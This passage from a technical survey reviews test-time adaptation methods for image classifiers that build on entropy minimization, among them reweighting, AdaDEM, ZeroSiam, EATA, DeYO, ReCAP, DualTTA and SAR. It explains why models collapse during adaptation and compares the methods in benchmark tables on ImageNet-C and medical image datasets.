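Nielen and colleagues replace the possibly biased share $q_{\hat y(x)}$ with $1/C$ and keep the distribution within each predicted class. This gives a balanced distribution $p^*(x)=p(x)/(C\,q_{\hat y(x)})$. The model still receives images from $p$, so each image's entropy has to carry the ratio $p^*(x)/p(x)$ as a weight:

$$L=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{H(p_i)}{C\,q_{\hat y_i}}.$$

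At hospital 5, a patch predicted as normal gets a weight of $1/(2\times0.85)\approx0.59$ and a patch predicted as a tumor gets $1/(2\times0.15)\approx3.33$. Each predicted class then has half the total weight. A batch of 64 images can't cover a thousand classes, so the method, called Distribution Shift Bias Reduction, keeps a running average of each class's share of the predictions. The average starts at $1/C$ for every class, and in the default version each new batch contributes a tenth of the updated average.

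In the two-class example with a shift of 2, the model predicts class A for one of the six images and class B for the other five, so the weights are 3 and 0.6. Weighting changes the sum of derivatives from −0.37 to −0.10. Descent still moves toward collapse, though much more weakly, because the only image left in class A lies so close to the boundary that its gradient is almost zero, even after weighting. Reweighting raises the largest shift that descent can undo from about 1.4 to about 1.9.

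The method did well in practice. Nielen and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies of the individual classes, so that a constant answer gains nothing from a frequent class:

| Data | ResNet: none | Tent | Reweighted | Transformer: none | Tent | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, five hospitals | 87.4 | 87.9 | 96.5 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 95.6 |
| Tumors of four organs | 86.6 | 88.5 | 89.9 | 87.1 | 87.4 | 88.8 |
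| Mammograms | 59.4 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Brain MRI | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 37.2 | 37.4 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 48.8 | 39.8 | 51.9 | 64.4 |

Tent's average accuracy across the five hospitals barely differs from the unadapted model's because collapses offset its gains. Its accuracy fell to about 50% on a substantial fraction of the twenty hospital pairs, while the reweighted version collapsed on none. On the foggy ImageNet-C images, reweighting removed the initial bias after about 400 batches. It also led the model to predict classes that the unadapted model almost never predicted. In one test, garden spiders made up 0.16% of the images. The unadapted model predicted that class for 0.00% of images, Tent for 0.10%, and the reweighted version for 0.15%.

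The area under the ROC curve indicates that reweighting mainly corrected where the models drew the line between tumor and normal patches. This area measures how well a model ranks tumor patches above normal ones, regardless of where it draws that line. For the ResNets at the five hospitals, the area was already 97.0% without adaptation and rose only to 98.8%, while balanced accuracy rose by nine points. The unadapted models could mostly tell the patches apart but put too many on one side of the boundary. Across all four medical datasets, no method raised the average area by more than one point.

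Choosing $1/C$ assumes that the classes should have equal influence. It doesn't force the model to predict them equally often, since images with near-certain predictions contribute little gradient at any weight. But if a class is rare, the few images predicted as that class, correctly or not, receive very large weights. Temporary imbalance also causes problems. When the ImageNet-C images arrived sorted by class, the default version reached 42.2% with the transformer, against 53.0% for Tent. Using a slower running average raised the 42.2% to 56.2%. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the shares can get worse in such streams.

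### Reward and restraint inside the entropy

Reweighting does not change each image's entropy. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* traces the preference for dominant classes to the two terms of the entropy formula given earlier, $-\sum_i p_i z_i$ and $\ln\sum_i e^{z_i}$.

With $\bar z=\sum_j p_j z_j$, the average logit weighted by probability, descent on the first term changes logit $z_i$ in proportion to $p_i(z_i-\bar z+1)$. This is the reward. Descent on the second term changes it in proportion to $-p_i$, the restraint. For the earlier prediction of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two parts add up as follows:

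| Class probability | Reward | Restraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.832 | −0.600 | +0.232 |
| 0.3 | +0.208 | −0.300 | −0.092 |
| 0.1 | −0.040 | −0.100 | −0.140 |

The restraint offsets most of the leading class's reward. Removing it from Tent lowered a vision transformer's average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity from 53.1% to 48.6%, but raised a ResNet-50's slightly, from 40.0% to 41.7%.

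The paper identifies two weaknesses in this arrangement. The first is that the gradient vanishes for nearly certain predictions, which are the most reliable. The paper calls this reward collapse, but the term refers to the size of the gradient, not to a collapse of the predictions. The second weakness is easy-class bias. The restraint depends only on the current image's probabilities, so it is no stronger for a class the model has predicted ten thousand times than for one it has hardly predicted.

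The proposed replacement, AdaDEM, changes both parts:

$$L=-\frac1\delta\sum_i\left(p_i-\bar p_{k,i}\right)z_i.$$

Here $k$ is the predicted class, and $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute rewards over all classes, which puts images predicted with different certainty on a similar scale. The vector $\bar p_k$ is a running average of the probabilities for images predicted as class $k$. The gradient step treats $\delta$ and $\bar p_k$ as constants.

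Every entry of $\bar p_k$ starts at $1/C$, and the vector changes only when a batch contains a prediction of class $k$. If a class appears in every batch, its vector moves about 65% of the way from its starting value to the class's average confidence in ten batches, and the restraint on the class grows accordingly. With batches of 64, a class with 0.1% of the predictions appears in roughly one batch in sixteen, so the restraint on it stays weak for much longer. The method therefore puts more restraint on classes that dominate early, without assuming anything about the true class frequencies.

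With plain gradient descent, AdaDEM raised the transformer's average from 53.1% to 61.5%. Rescaling the reward alone, which restores the influence of confident images, gave 54.0%. The new restraint alone, which corrects the class bias, helped more and gave 58.1%. With momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, Tent reached 52.7% and AdaDEM reached 66.2%.

A new loss can make failure less likely, but whether the model fails still depends on the optimizer. The unadapted transformer classified 24.6% of the snowy images correctly. With momentum, Tent lowered this to 10.2% and AdaDEM raised it to 63.8%. With plain gradient descent, Tent scored 3.8% and AdaDEM 2.0%.

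### A detour for shortcuts

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, suggest that collapse comes from shortcuts that lower entropy without improving recognition, such as inflating the logits or aligning the logits of all images with a dominant class. They tracked both while Tent adapted a group-normalized ResNet-50 to snowy images. The logit vectors grew rapidly in length, and the component common to all images accounted for an increasing share of that length.

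Their remedy borrows from self-supervised learning, where a network learns to give similar representations to two altered versions of an image. The network could do this perfectly by giving every image the same representation. Methods such as SimSiam avoid this by passing one version's representation through an extra layer and using the other's as a fixed target.

ZeroSiam creates two such branches from a single pass through the network. The target branch sends an image's features straight to the classifier and produces the prediction $r$. The online branch first passes the features through a small linear layer, the predictor, and produces $o$. The loss is

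$$L=H(o)+D_{\text{KL}}(o\,\|\,r)+D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,o),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. A stop-gradient treats $r$ as a constant, so the step can't reduce the disagreement by changing the target directly. Writing out the divergences cancels the entropy term:

$$L=-\sum_c o_c\ln r_c-\sum_c r_c\ln o_c+\text{constant}.$$

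The predictor starts as the identity, so $o$ and $r$ are initially equal. The gradient of the first sum with respect to the logits is then the entropy gradient, and the gradient of the second, $o-r$, is zero. If the predictor stayed frozen, ZeroSiam would be the same as Tent. Once the predictor learns, it can lower entropy quickly, for instance by enlarging features that favor a dominant class. This makes $o$ differ from $r$, and the second sum pulls them back together. The model's answers come from the target branch, so they bypass any shortcuts the predictor has learned.

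Chen and colleagues tested five networks that do not use batch normalization. The table gives average accuracy on shuffled ImageNet-C images at the highest severity:

| Network | No adaptation | Tent | ZeroSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6 | 25.1 | 48.6 |
| ViT-Base | 29.9 | 47.9 | 62.6 |
| ViT-Small | 22.9 | 33.6 | 49.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 34.7 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Swin-Tiny | 31.3 | 29.5 | 47.2 |

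The ResNet-50's accuracy under fog was 33.6% without adaptation, 3.1% with Tent and 59.1% with ZeroSiam. Tent and ZeroSiam both took 193 seconds to process 50,000 images with ViT-Base, so ZeroSiam's extra layer added no measurable time.

ZeroSiam ran with higher learning rates than Tent in this table, so other tests are needed to isolate the effect of its design. The tests below used streams sorted by class, which make collapse more likely. With the network's learning rate held fixed, ResNet-50 reached 14.3% accuracy with a frozen predictor and up to 51.4% with a learning one. Removing the stop-gradient lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 20.5%. For ViT-Base, even a fixed predictor with small random deviations from the identity raised Tent's accuracy from 47.3% to 60.7%, close to the learned predictor's 64.1%. Most of the protection therefore comes from making the branches differ rather than from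 what the predictor learns.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the online entropy stays above a positive minimum, and they conclude that collapsed solutions are no longer valid minima. But the proof assumes that the target branch has not collapsed, and it requires a large enough weight on the disagreement, whereas the experiments set that weight to one. ZeroSiam makes collapse harder to reach, but a collapsed solution can still minimize the original loss, because the entropy and both divergences are zero when both branches give every image the same one-hot answer.

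ZeroSiam can sometimes restore a model that has already collapsed. Chen and colleagues let models collapse under Tent, then continued adapting them with ZeroSiam, starting from a randomly altered predictor. Accuracy recovered in four of seven cases, once after about 300 batches. Since adaptation had changed only scale and shift parameters, the weights that distinguish the classes were still intact.

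### One cause or several

These accounts describe different parts of the same process. A model can minimize entropy by confidently predicting the same class for every input. Distribution shift can leave the model where gradient descent leads to this solution, and the gradient updates then raise the probability of whichever class already dominates its predictions. The two-class example shows all three parts with only one adjustable parameter.

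The success of balancing supports Nielen and colleagues' claim that prediction bias matters, as does the larger contribution of AdaDEM's class-dependent restraint. But correcting bias may not be the only effective intervention. ZeroSiam brought the group-normalized ResNet-50 to 48.6% without estimating class frequencies, almost the same as the 48.8% from reweighting. The comparison is rough because Tent scored 25.1% in one study and 32.2% in the other. Nielen and colleagues traced their higher baseline results to a different way of installing the software.

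The root cause may instead be overconfidence. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *COME*, call it the fatal limitation of entropy minimization and say that it tends to result in collapse. Scaling up an image's logits can't change its predicted class, but Tent can enlarge logits only through parameters that all images share, so a change that enlarges one image's logits may shift another's toward a different class. When Chen and colleagues adapted models solely to enlarge their logits, accuracy fell to zero for every model, so growing logits can do severe damage on their own.

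Wrong predictions alone don't necessarily cause collapse either. Press and colleagues improved a model by adapting it only on images it had misclassified. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test at the highest severity, one image at a time and without batch normalization. Tent's average accuracy over the five networks was 21.7%, below the 29.0% without adaptation, while ZeroSiam reached 52.0%. The two tests differ in several respects, so they don't show which condition made Tent fail. In the two-class example, the outcome depends on whether the errors pull in the same direction. Three misclassified images on the same side of the boundary reinforce one another, while errors on opposite sides partly cancel.

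## Selecting which test samples to learn from

An entropy-minimization step can make a classifier worse when wrong predictions push its parameters in the same direction. Several methods therefore take the gradient step only on images that pass certain tests, though they still predict a class for every image in the batch, as Tent does.

### Reliable and non-redundant images

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced EATA in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* after a preliminary experiment with Tent. They took ImageNet-C images with medium-severity Gaussian noise, sorted them by prediction entropy, and adapted a ResNet-50 on different portions of them. Low-entropy images contributed more to accuracy than high-entropy ones, and adding images with very high entropy lowered accuracy.

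EATA uses an image only if it is reliable and non-redundant. An image is reliable if its prediction entropy $H(p)$ is below a threshold $E_0=0.4\ln C$, which is 0.92 for ten classes and 2.76 for a thousand. It is non-redundant if its prediction $p$ differs enough from $m$, a running average of the predictions already used for adaptation. Similar predictions produce similar gradients, so a near-duplicate costs computation and adds little. The weight of an image in the entropy loss is

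$$S(x)=e^{E_0-H(p)}\cdot\mathbb{1}[H(p)<E_0]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\cos(p,m)<\varepsilon],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The cosine similarity $\cos(p,m)$ is 1 if the two vectors are proportional and 0 if they have no class in common. Niu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

The weight of an accepted image rises from 1 at the entropy threshold to $C^{0.4}$ at zero entropy, which is 2.5 with ten classes and 15.8 with a thousand. The larger weight partly offsets the small entropy gradient of confident predictions.

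Suppose a ten-class model has adapted mostly on cats, so that $m$ is 0.28 for cats and 0.08 for every other class. Four new images arrive:

| Prediction | Entropy | Similarity to $m$ | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat 0.95, dog 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.77 | redundant | 0 |
| ship 0.95, truck 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.23 | used | 2.06 |
| ship 0.80, truck 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 | used | 1.52 |
| ship 0.50, truck 0.30, airplane 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.35 | unreliable | 0 |

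The right value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of classes. If $m$ is uniform, the similarity equals $1/(\sqrt{C}\,\lVert p\rVert)$, and since $\lVert p\rVert$ is at most 1, it can't fall below $1/\sqrt{C}$. That minimum is 0.32 for ten classes and 0.03 for a thousand, just under the two thresholds Niu and colleagues chose. With a uniform $m$, the redundancy test also rejects some uncertain predictions, because spreading probability over several classes makes $\lVert p\rVert$ smaller, which raises the similarity.

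On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, Tent had an average error of 57.4% and used a backward pass for each of the 50,000 images per corruption. EATA had an average error of 52.2% and used 25,150 backward passes. On Gaussian noise, the entropy test and weights lowered the error from 71.6% to 65.7% and the number of backward passes to 26,694. Adding the redundancy test lowered the error to 65.0% and the number of backward passes to 19,121, so it mainly reduced computation.

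Halving the backward passes reduces the running time by much less than half. PyTorch computes gradients for a whole batch even if most images have a weight of zero, so Niu and colleagues ran the selected images through the network again in a smaller batch. With this extra forward pass, EATA took 102 seconds for 50,000 images, compared with 113 for Tent.

EATA also has a penalty against forgetting the source data:

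$$\beta\sum_i\omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{o})^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is an affine parameter, $\theta_i^{o}$ is its value in the source model, and $\omega_i$ is its estimated importance. Before adaptation, the source model assigns hard pseudo-labels to a small set of images that resemble the source data. $\omega_i$ is the average squared gradient of the cross-entropy on these labels, which estimates the Fisher information. EATA therefore needs these images as well as the model and the target data, though about 500 are enough for ImageNet.

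The penalty hardly affects accuracy on corrupted images. ETA, a variant without it, had an average error of 51.9%. The penalty helps on longer streams. When a model adapted to one corruption after another without a reset, Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell toward zero after the first three corruptions, while EATA remained accurate on both. Press and colleagues report that in their earlier tests on long streams, every adaptation method except EATA eventually lost accuracy.

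Later methods reuse these tests. SAR keeps the entropy threshold, and *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) keeps both criteria.

### Confident predictions that rest on the background

Low entropy is a poor sign of reliability if the model is confident for the wrong reason. In *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures where the background usually matches the kind of bird in the training data. They split the test images into four groups by bird and background. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the quarter of the images with the lowest entropy had more errors than the rest. Heat maps suggested that the model relied mainly on the bird when it was right and more on the background when it was wrong.

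A linear classifier with two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, shows why entropy can't tell these cases apart. Let $v$ hold an image's features, let the logit be $\theta^\top v$, and let $\hat y$ be the predicted class. An entropy step on this image moves $\theta$ in the direction of $\hat y v$. The gap between the average logits of the two classes therefore changes in proportion to

$$\hat y\,v^\top(\bar v_{+}-\bar v_{-}),$$

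where $\bar v_{+}$ and $\bar v_{-}$ are the average features of the two classes in the target data. If the product is negative, the step brings the classes closer together, and Lee and colleagues call the image harmful.

Suppose the features are shape and background, $\theta=(3,3)$, and the target averages differ by $(0.4,-0.6)$, so the background now points to the wrong class. Images with $v=(0.9,0.2)$ and $v=(0.2,0.9)$ both have a logit of 3.3, so they have the same entropy. The dot product of $v$ with the difference in averages is $+0.24$ for the first image and $-0.46$ for the second, so only the second is harmful to learn from.

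Their method, DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object"), tests how much a prediction depends on shape. It cuts the image into a grid of four by four patches, shuffles them to get $x'$, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

$$\text{PLPD}(x)=p_{\hat y}(x)-p_{\hat y}(x').$$

PLPD stands for pseudo-label probability difference. If shuffling removed exactly the shape feature in the example, the first image's probability would fall from 0.96 to 0.65, and the second's would fall only to 0.94. DeYO uses an image only if its entropy is low and its PLPD is above a threshold, which works best between 0.2 and 0.3, so it would use only the first image. It gives each accepted image the weight $e^{E_0-H(p)}+e^{\text{PLPD}}$, where $E_0$ is again a constant.

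Lee and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds and on ColoredMNIST, where color is a misleading cue for the class of a digit. The table gives accuracy over all images and in the worst group:

| Method | ColoredMNIST: all | Worst group | Waterbirds: all | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4 | 20.1 | 83.2 | 64.9 |
| Tent | 57.1 | 9.8 | 83.0 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 60.8 | 18.0 | 82.4 | 52.4 |
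| DeYO | 78.2 | 67.4 | 87.4 | 73.9 |

EATA lowered accuracy in all four columns, which is strong evidence that selecting by entropy fails when the model's confidence comes from a misleading cue. DeYO's advantage was much smaller on ordinary corruptions. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, DeYO reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for EATA and 43.1% for Tent.

PLPD still helped identify correct predictions on images with Gaussian noise. The model was right on 49.1% of the images that passed both the entropy and PLPD tests, compared with 33.5% of those that passed only the entropy test. But only 9.9% of all the images passed both tests, and the model was wrong on about half of those.

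Shuffling patches works as a test only if shape should decide the class. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that some predictions properly depend on texture or fine detail. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, they measured an accuracy of 59.1% for DeYO, the same as without adaptation, and 61.1% for Tent.

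### Confidence across a region

Two images with nearly the same features can push a model toward different classes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Entropy* that such disagreement between neighbors was much more common when class frequencies shifted during the stream than under standard conditions. Adapting on images with low entropy but inconsistent neighbors still led to collapse. Adapting only on images with consistent neighbors worked about as well as adapting on both kinds.

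Their method, ReCAP, evaluates a region around each image. Let $z$ be the image's feature vector just before the final layer, and let the region be a normal distribution centered on $z$. Its spread comes from the variance of the features on a few hundred source images, which makes ReCAP another method that needs a little source data. The aim is to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p(\tilde z))\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(p(z)\,\|\,p(\tilde z))\bigr],$$

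where $\tilde z$ is a random point in the region and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The first term is the average entropy in the region. The second grows when the predictions there differ from the one at the center.

Sampling many points would be slow, so ReCAP replaces each term with an upper bound that it can compute directly. If $s_{ij}^2$ is the variance of the difference between logits $i$ and $j$ across the region, the bound on the second term is

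$$\sum_j p_j\ln\sum_i p_i\,e^{s_{ij}^2/2}.$$

For a two-class prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.10 if the variance is 1 and 0.64 if it is 4, although the entropy at the center is 0.33 in both cases. ReCAP also selects and weights images using the bound on the first term, which Hu and colleagues call regional entropy, as EATA does with ordinary entropy.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity under three difficult conditions. The table gives average accuracy for a group-normalized ResNet-50 and a vision transformer:

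| Condition | ResNet: EATA | DeYO | ReCAP | Transformer: EATA | DeYO | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 36.5 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 46.6 | 64.1 | 65.7 |
| Mixed corruptions | 38.1 | 38.6 | 41.5 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Shifting class frequencies | 31.7 | 44.3 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 60.8 | 63.0 |

Combining ReCAP's loss with DeYO's selection raised all six averages by a further 0.2 to 2.9 points, so a better loss and a better filter partly solve different problems. The running times for 50,000 images were 110 seconds for Tent, 116 for ReCAP, 118 for EATA and 144 for DeYO, which also has to classify the shuffled images. EATA took longer than Tent in this comparison, even though it runs fewer backward passes.

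Selecting samples does not rule out collapse. Lee and colleagues ran DeYO repeatedly on foggy images with the same ResNet and shifting class frequencies. Accuracy averaged 39.7% with a standard deviation of 27.4 points, so some runs probably failed completely. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by adapting only on the images with the lowest entropy, and concluded that the entropy objective itself caused the collapse.

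### Learning from predictions that are probably wrong

*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* proposes DualTTA, a method that uses some of the images that other methods discard. It lowers the entropy of predictions that are probably right and raises the entropy of those that are probably wrong.

To sort them, it compares each prediction with two others. One comes from a patch-shuffled image, as in DeYO. For the other, DualTTA randomly changes the mean and standard deviation of the channels in one layer, which alters the style of the image but should preserve its content. Let $d_a$ be the fall in the predicted class's probability after shuffling, and $d_s$ the fall after the change of style. DualTTA treats a prediction as probably right if $d_a>0.4$ and $d_s<0.7$, and as probably wrong if $d_a<0.4$ and $d_s>0.7$. It ignores all other images. With sample weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that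 give more influence to confident predictions, the loss is

$$L=\sum_{\text{right}}\alpha(x)H(p)-0.5\sum_{\text{wrong}}\beta(x)H(p).$$

A probability can fall by more than 0.7 only if it started above 0.7. The second sum therefore covers confident predictions that depend on style, which an entropy filter alone would accept.

On images with impulse noise, 71% of the predictions in the first set were correct and 82% of those in the second were wrong. Across ImageNet-C, DualTTA used 25.8% of the images and moved the predictions on about three quarters of them in the right direction. Nguyen and colleagues found that EATA used only 11.7%, whereas Niu and colleagues measured half. The share a filter discards therefore depends heavily on the model and settings.

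DualTTA reached 82.1% accuracy on ColoredMNIST, compared with 78.0% for DeYO in the same study, and 61.5% on Office-Home. Most of the improvement came from better selection. When DualTTA did not learn from the images it had probably misclassified, its accuracy was still 80.7% on ColoredMNIST and 61.1% on Office-Home.

On ImageNet-C, DualTTA beat EATA by 2.7 points on a batch-normalized ResNet-50 and by 0.6 on a vision transformer, but lost by 3.6 on a group-normalized ResNet-50. With DualTTA, the group-normalized network scored 20.7% on foggy images, compared with 34.0% without adaptation and 58.3% with EATA. The unadapted batch-normalized network averaged only 0.8%, whereas other studies report 18%, so the setups differed somehow and the numbers aren't comparable across papers.

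### Whether filtering wastes useful images

In Press and colleagues' removal experiment, Tent lost little without its most confident predictions, which is a reason to doubt that adaptation should be restricted to them. Nielen and colleagues add that high-entropy images are not always harmful, that thresholds must be set for each dataset and model, and that discarding images is wasteful where data are scarce, as they often are in medicine.

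Uncertain images may be useful on their own but still do harm when added to confident ones. The harm also seems to depend on the severity of the corruption. On Gaussian noise at severity 3, which Press and colleagues used, EATA's selection and weighting lowered Tent's error by only 2.7 points, from 45.3% to 42.6%, compared with 6.6 points at severity 5.

Filtering did not reduce accuracy in a test with little data either. With 256 images corrupted by Gaussian noise, Niu and colleagues measured 13.7% accuracy for Tent and 14.8% for EATA. With 4,096 images, the figures were 17.5% and 23.5%. These results address the concern about scarce data for only one corruption, and medical images with two classes could behave differently.

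The objection applies more strongly to discarding images than to giving them less weight. Lee and colleagues tested the two separately and together on ImageNet-C. Tent reached 43.1% accuracy. Adding an entropy filter alone raised this to 44.3%, entropy weights alone to 45.9%, and both to 47.4%. Giving uncertain images less weight therefore helped more than removing them, though the weights may also have changed the size of the update steps.

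Another approach is to reconsider rejected images, because an image just above the entropy threshold may fall below it once the model has adapted a little. In *POEM*, Yi, Deng and colleagues (2025) select images, update the model and select again within the same batch, until the selection stops changing or they reach a set number of rounds. They found few images that crossed the threshold this way, but these had the most confident pseudo-labels of any group. Filtering also remains common. For example, *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* uses DeYO's two tests as its standard selection step.

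### A study in which EATA barely adapted

An August 2026 study by Guha Majumdar and Saha seems to show that filtering can stop adaptation. They compared recomputed statistics, Tent and their own version of EATA on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They used a Wide-ResNet, batches of 200 images and a fresh copy of the source model for each combination.

| | Recomputed statistics | Tent | EATA |
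|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain in accuracy (points) | 12.17 | 13.29 | 12.25 |
| 95% interval for the gain | 9.40 to 15.10 | 10.28 to 16.29 | 9.41 to 15.21 |
| Gain on noise (points) | 25.94 | 27.95 | 26.06 |
| Gain on weather (points) | 4.55 | 5.10 | 4.59 |
| Conditions made worse | 7 of 75 | 6 of 75 | 7 of 75 |

The intervals overlap, and Guha Majumdar and Saha warn against treating the ranking of the three methods as established. But the width of the intervals comes mostly from variation in the gain between conditions, so a paired comparison of the methods on the same 75 conditions would be more informative.

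The three methods lowered accuracy under nearly the same conditions. All three did so on brightness at severities 1 to 3 and on the mildest fog, contrast and defocus blur. Recomputed statistics and EATA also lowered accuracy slightly on fog at severity 2. The source model was already at least 90% accurate in these conditions, so there was little to correct. The losses were small. On the mildest brightness change, Tent lost 1.14 points, EATA 0.89 and recomputed statistics 0.79.

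They varied the batch size on six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, where the source model's accuracy was 68.5%:

| Images per batch | Recomputed statistics | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.27 | 83.82 | 82.28 |
| 128 | 83.35 | 85.06 | 83.39 |
| 512 | 83.62 | 84.77 | 83.80 |

Larger batches give better estimates of the statistics, and the two other methods improved with batch size in all twelve conditions. Tent did so in only five, and in the other seven its accuracy peaked at a batch size of 128. A likely reason is that larger batches leave fewer gradient steps. 10,000 images provide 79 steps in batches of 128 but only 20 in batches of 512. The study did not vary the number of steps separately, so this explanation is untested.

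EATA's accuracy differed from that of recomputed statistics by only 0.09 points on average, a similarity that Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute to EATA's reliability filter. In a stream of 256 batches without resets, both methods scored 72.46% on Gaussian noise when it first appeared and again 160 batches later, while Tent improved from 74.37% to 76.37%.

Their settings suggest a different cause. The entropy threshold was $0.4\ln 10$, as in the original, but the similarity threshold of 0.05 and the penalty weight $\beta$ of 2,000 were the values Niu and colleagues used for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the original values were 0.4 and 1.

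With ten equally frequent classes, the similarity stays above about 0.32, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects nearly every image as redundant, however confident the prediction. A confident image could pass only if its class had a probability below about 1.6% in the running average $m$, compared with 10% for a typical class. The first batch is exempt from this test because $m$ doesn't exist yet. After that, the model probably received almost no entropy gradient, while a penalty 2,000 times as strong as intended kept its parameters near their source values.

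In the original CIFAR-10-C experiments, EATA used 8,153 of every 10,000 images and had an error of 19.7%, compared with 20.2% for Tent and 28.4% without adaptation. Guha Majumdar and Saha used different networks and optimizers, and did not record per-image entropy or confidence. The present results do not show that reliability filtering makes adaptation inactive. Repeating the experiment with the original thresholds and counting the accepted images would settle whether it does.

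## Sharpness-aware entropy minimization

Filters such as EATA's remove uncertain predictions from the update, but some of the remaining images can still push a model toward collapse. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, therefore combined a filter with a change to the gradient step itself. Their method, SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimization), is meant for three conditions that they call wild:

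- Mixed shifts: the stream contains several kinds of corruption at once.
- Tiny batches: the model adapts on a few images at a time, or on one.
- Changing class frequencies: the mix of classes varies along the stream and can be very uneven at any moment.

One experiment simulates changing class frequencies by dividing a stream into 1,000 stages, one for each ImageNet class. In each stage, one class is more likely to appear than the others, which are all equally likely. In the most extreme version, all the images of one class arrive before those of the next.

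### Three kinds of normalization under wild conditions

All three conditions distort batch statistics. A single mean and variance can't fit a mixture of corruptions, and estimates from a tiny batch are noisy. If a batch contains only one class, its statistics reflect both the class and the corruption. For example, when every image shows a frog, subtracting the mean from a channel that responds to green removes evidence for frogs.

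Group and layer normalization avoid these distortions because they treat each image separately. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a batch-normalized ResNet-50 (BN), a group-normalized ResNet-50 (GN) and a vision transformer with layer normalization (LN). The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C:

| Stream | BN, severity 5 | GN, severity 5 | LN, severity 5 | BN, severity 3 | GN, severity 3 | LN, severity 3 |
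|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 39.8 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Tent, single images | 0.1 | 21.5 | 47.7 | 0.2 | 55.2 | 69.2 |
| Tent, class by class | 2.1 | 22.0 | 47.3 | 3.4 | 55.4 | 69.5 |
| Tent, mixed corruptions | 2.3 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 41.1 | 33.1 | 70.2 |

The batch-normalized network fails at both severities when images arrive one at a time or class by class. The other two networks improve at severity 3, which supports the conclusion that networks without batch statistics adapt more stably.

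The case against batch normalization is weaker for mixed corruptions. At severity 3, Tent slightly improved the batch-normalized network but lowered the accuracy of the group-normalized one by 21 points. Batch normalization can also cope with mixed corruptions when the adaptation method filters samples, as EATA does. EATA raised the batch-normalized network's accuracy by 8.8 points at severity 5 and 12.9 at severity 3, compared with 7.5 and 2.1 for the group-normalized one.

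The mixed stream is also fifteen times as long as a stream with one corruption, with 750,000 images, or about 11,700 updates in batches of 64. Its length alone could explain some of the collapses. On the batch-normalized network at severity 5, Tent's accuracy rose from 2.3% with batches of 64 to 16.4% with batches of 1,024. Niu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better statistics, but the larger batches also cut the number of updates to about 730, which left less opportunity for collapse. Even with the larger batches, accuracy stayed below the 18.0% without adaptation and far below the 42.6% that Tent reached when it adapted to each corruption separately.

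Layer normalization doesn't guarantee stability either. Tent lowered the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalization, from 47.7% to 29.4% on the class-by-class stream at severity 5. The transformer gained 17 points under the same conditions, so its stability must depend partly on other features of its architecture or training.

A different adaptation loss can also prevent the failure. Test-time training with rotation prediction raised the group-normalized network's accuracy to 40.9% on single images with severe Gaussian noise, compared with 2.5% for Tent. But it took 3,600 seconds to process 50,000 images, while Tent took 110.

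### Gradients that surge and then vanish

To find out why Tent still fails without batch statistics, Niu and colleagues adapted the group-normalized ResNet-50 to shuffled images with Gaussian noise. They recorded its predictions and its gradient norm, the length of the vector of derivatives for all adjustable parameters. Adaptation worked at severity 3, where the norm stayed within a steady range, but at severity 5 the model started to collapse after about 120 batches. The norm surged as the predictions began to concentrate on one class, then fell almost to zero.

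The gradients fall because, under the entropy formula, nearly certain predictions have almost no gradient. Niu and colleagues interpret the surge as a sign that some noisy images produce large gradients that disrupt adaptation. But the recording shows only that the surge and the collapse happen together. The large gradients could also be a symptom of a collapse that began with skewed predictions, as Nielen and colleagues argue.

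Discarding images with large gradients, or clipping the gradients at a maximum size, might prevent collapse, but both need a threshold that is hard to choose because typical gradient norms differ between models and corruptions. Niu and colleagues tested clipping on the transformer, using images with severe shot noise that arrived class by class. The model still collapsed with a maximum norm of 1.0, while a maximum of 0.1 prevented collapse but left the model barely better than without adaptation.

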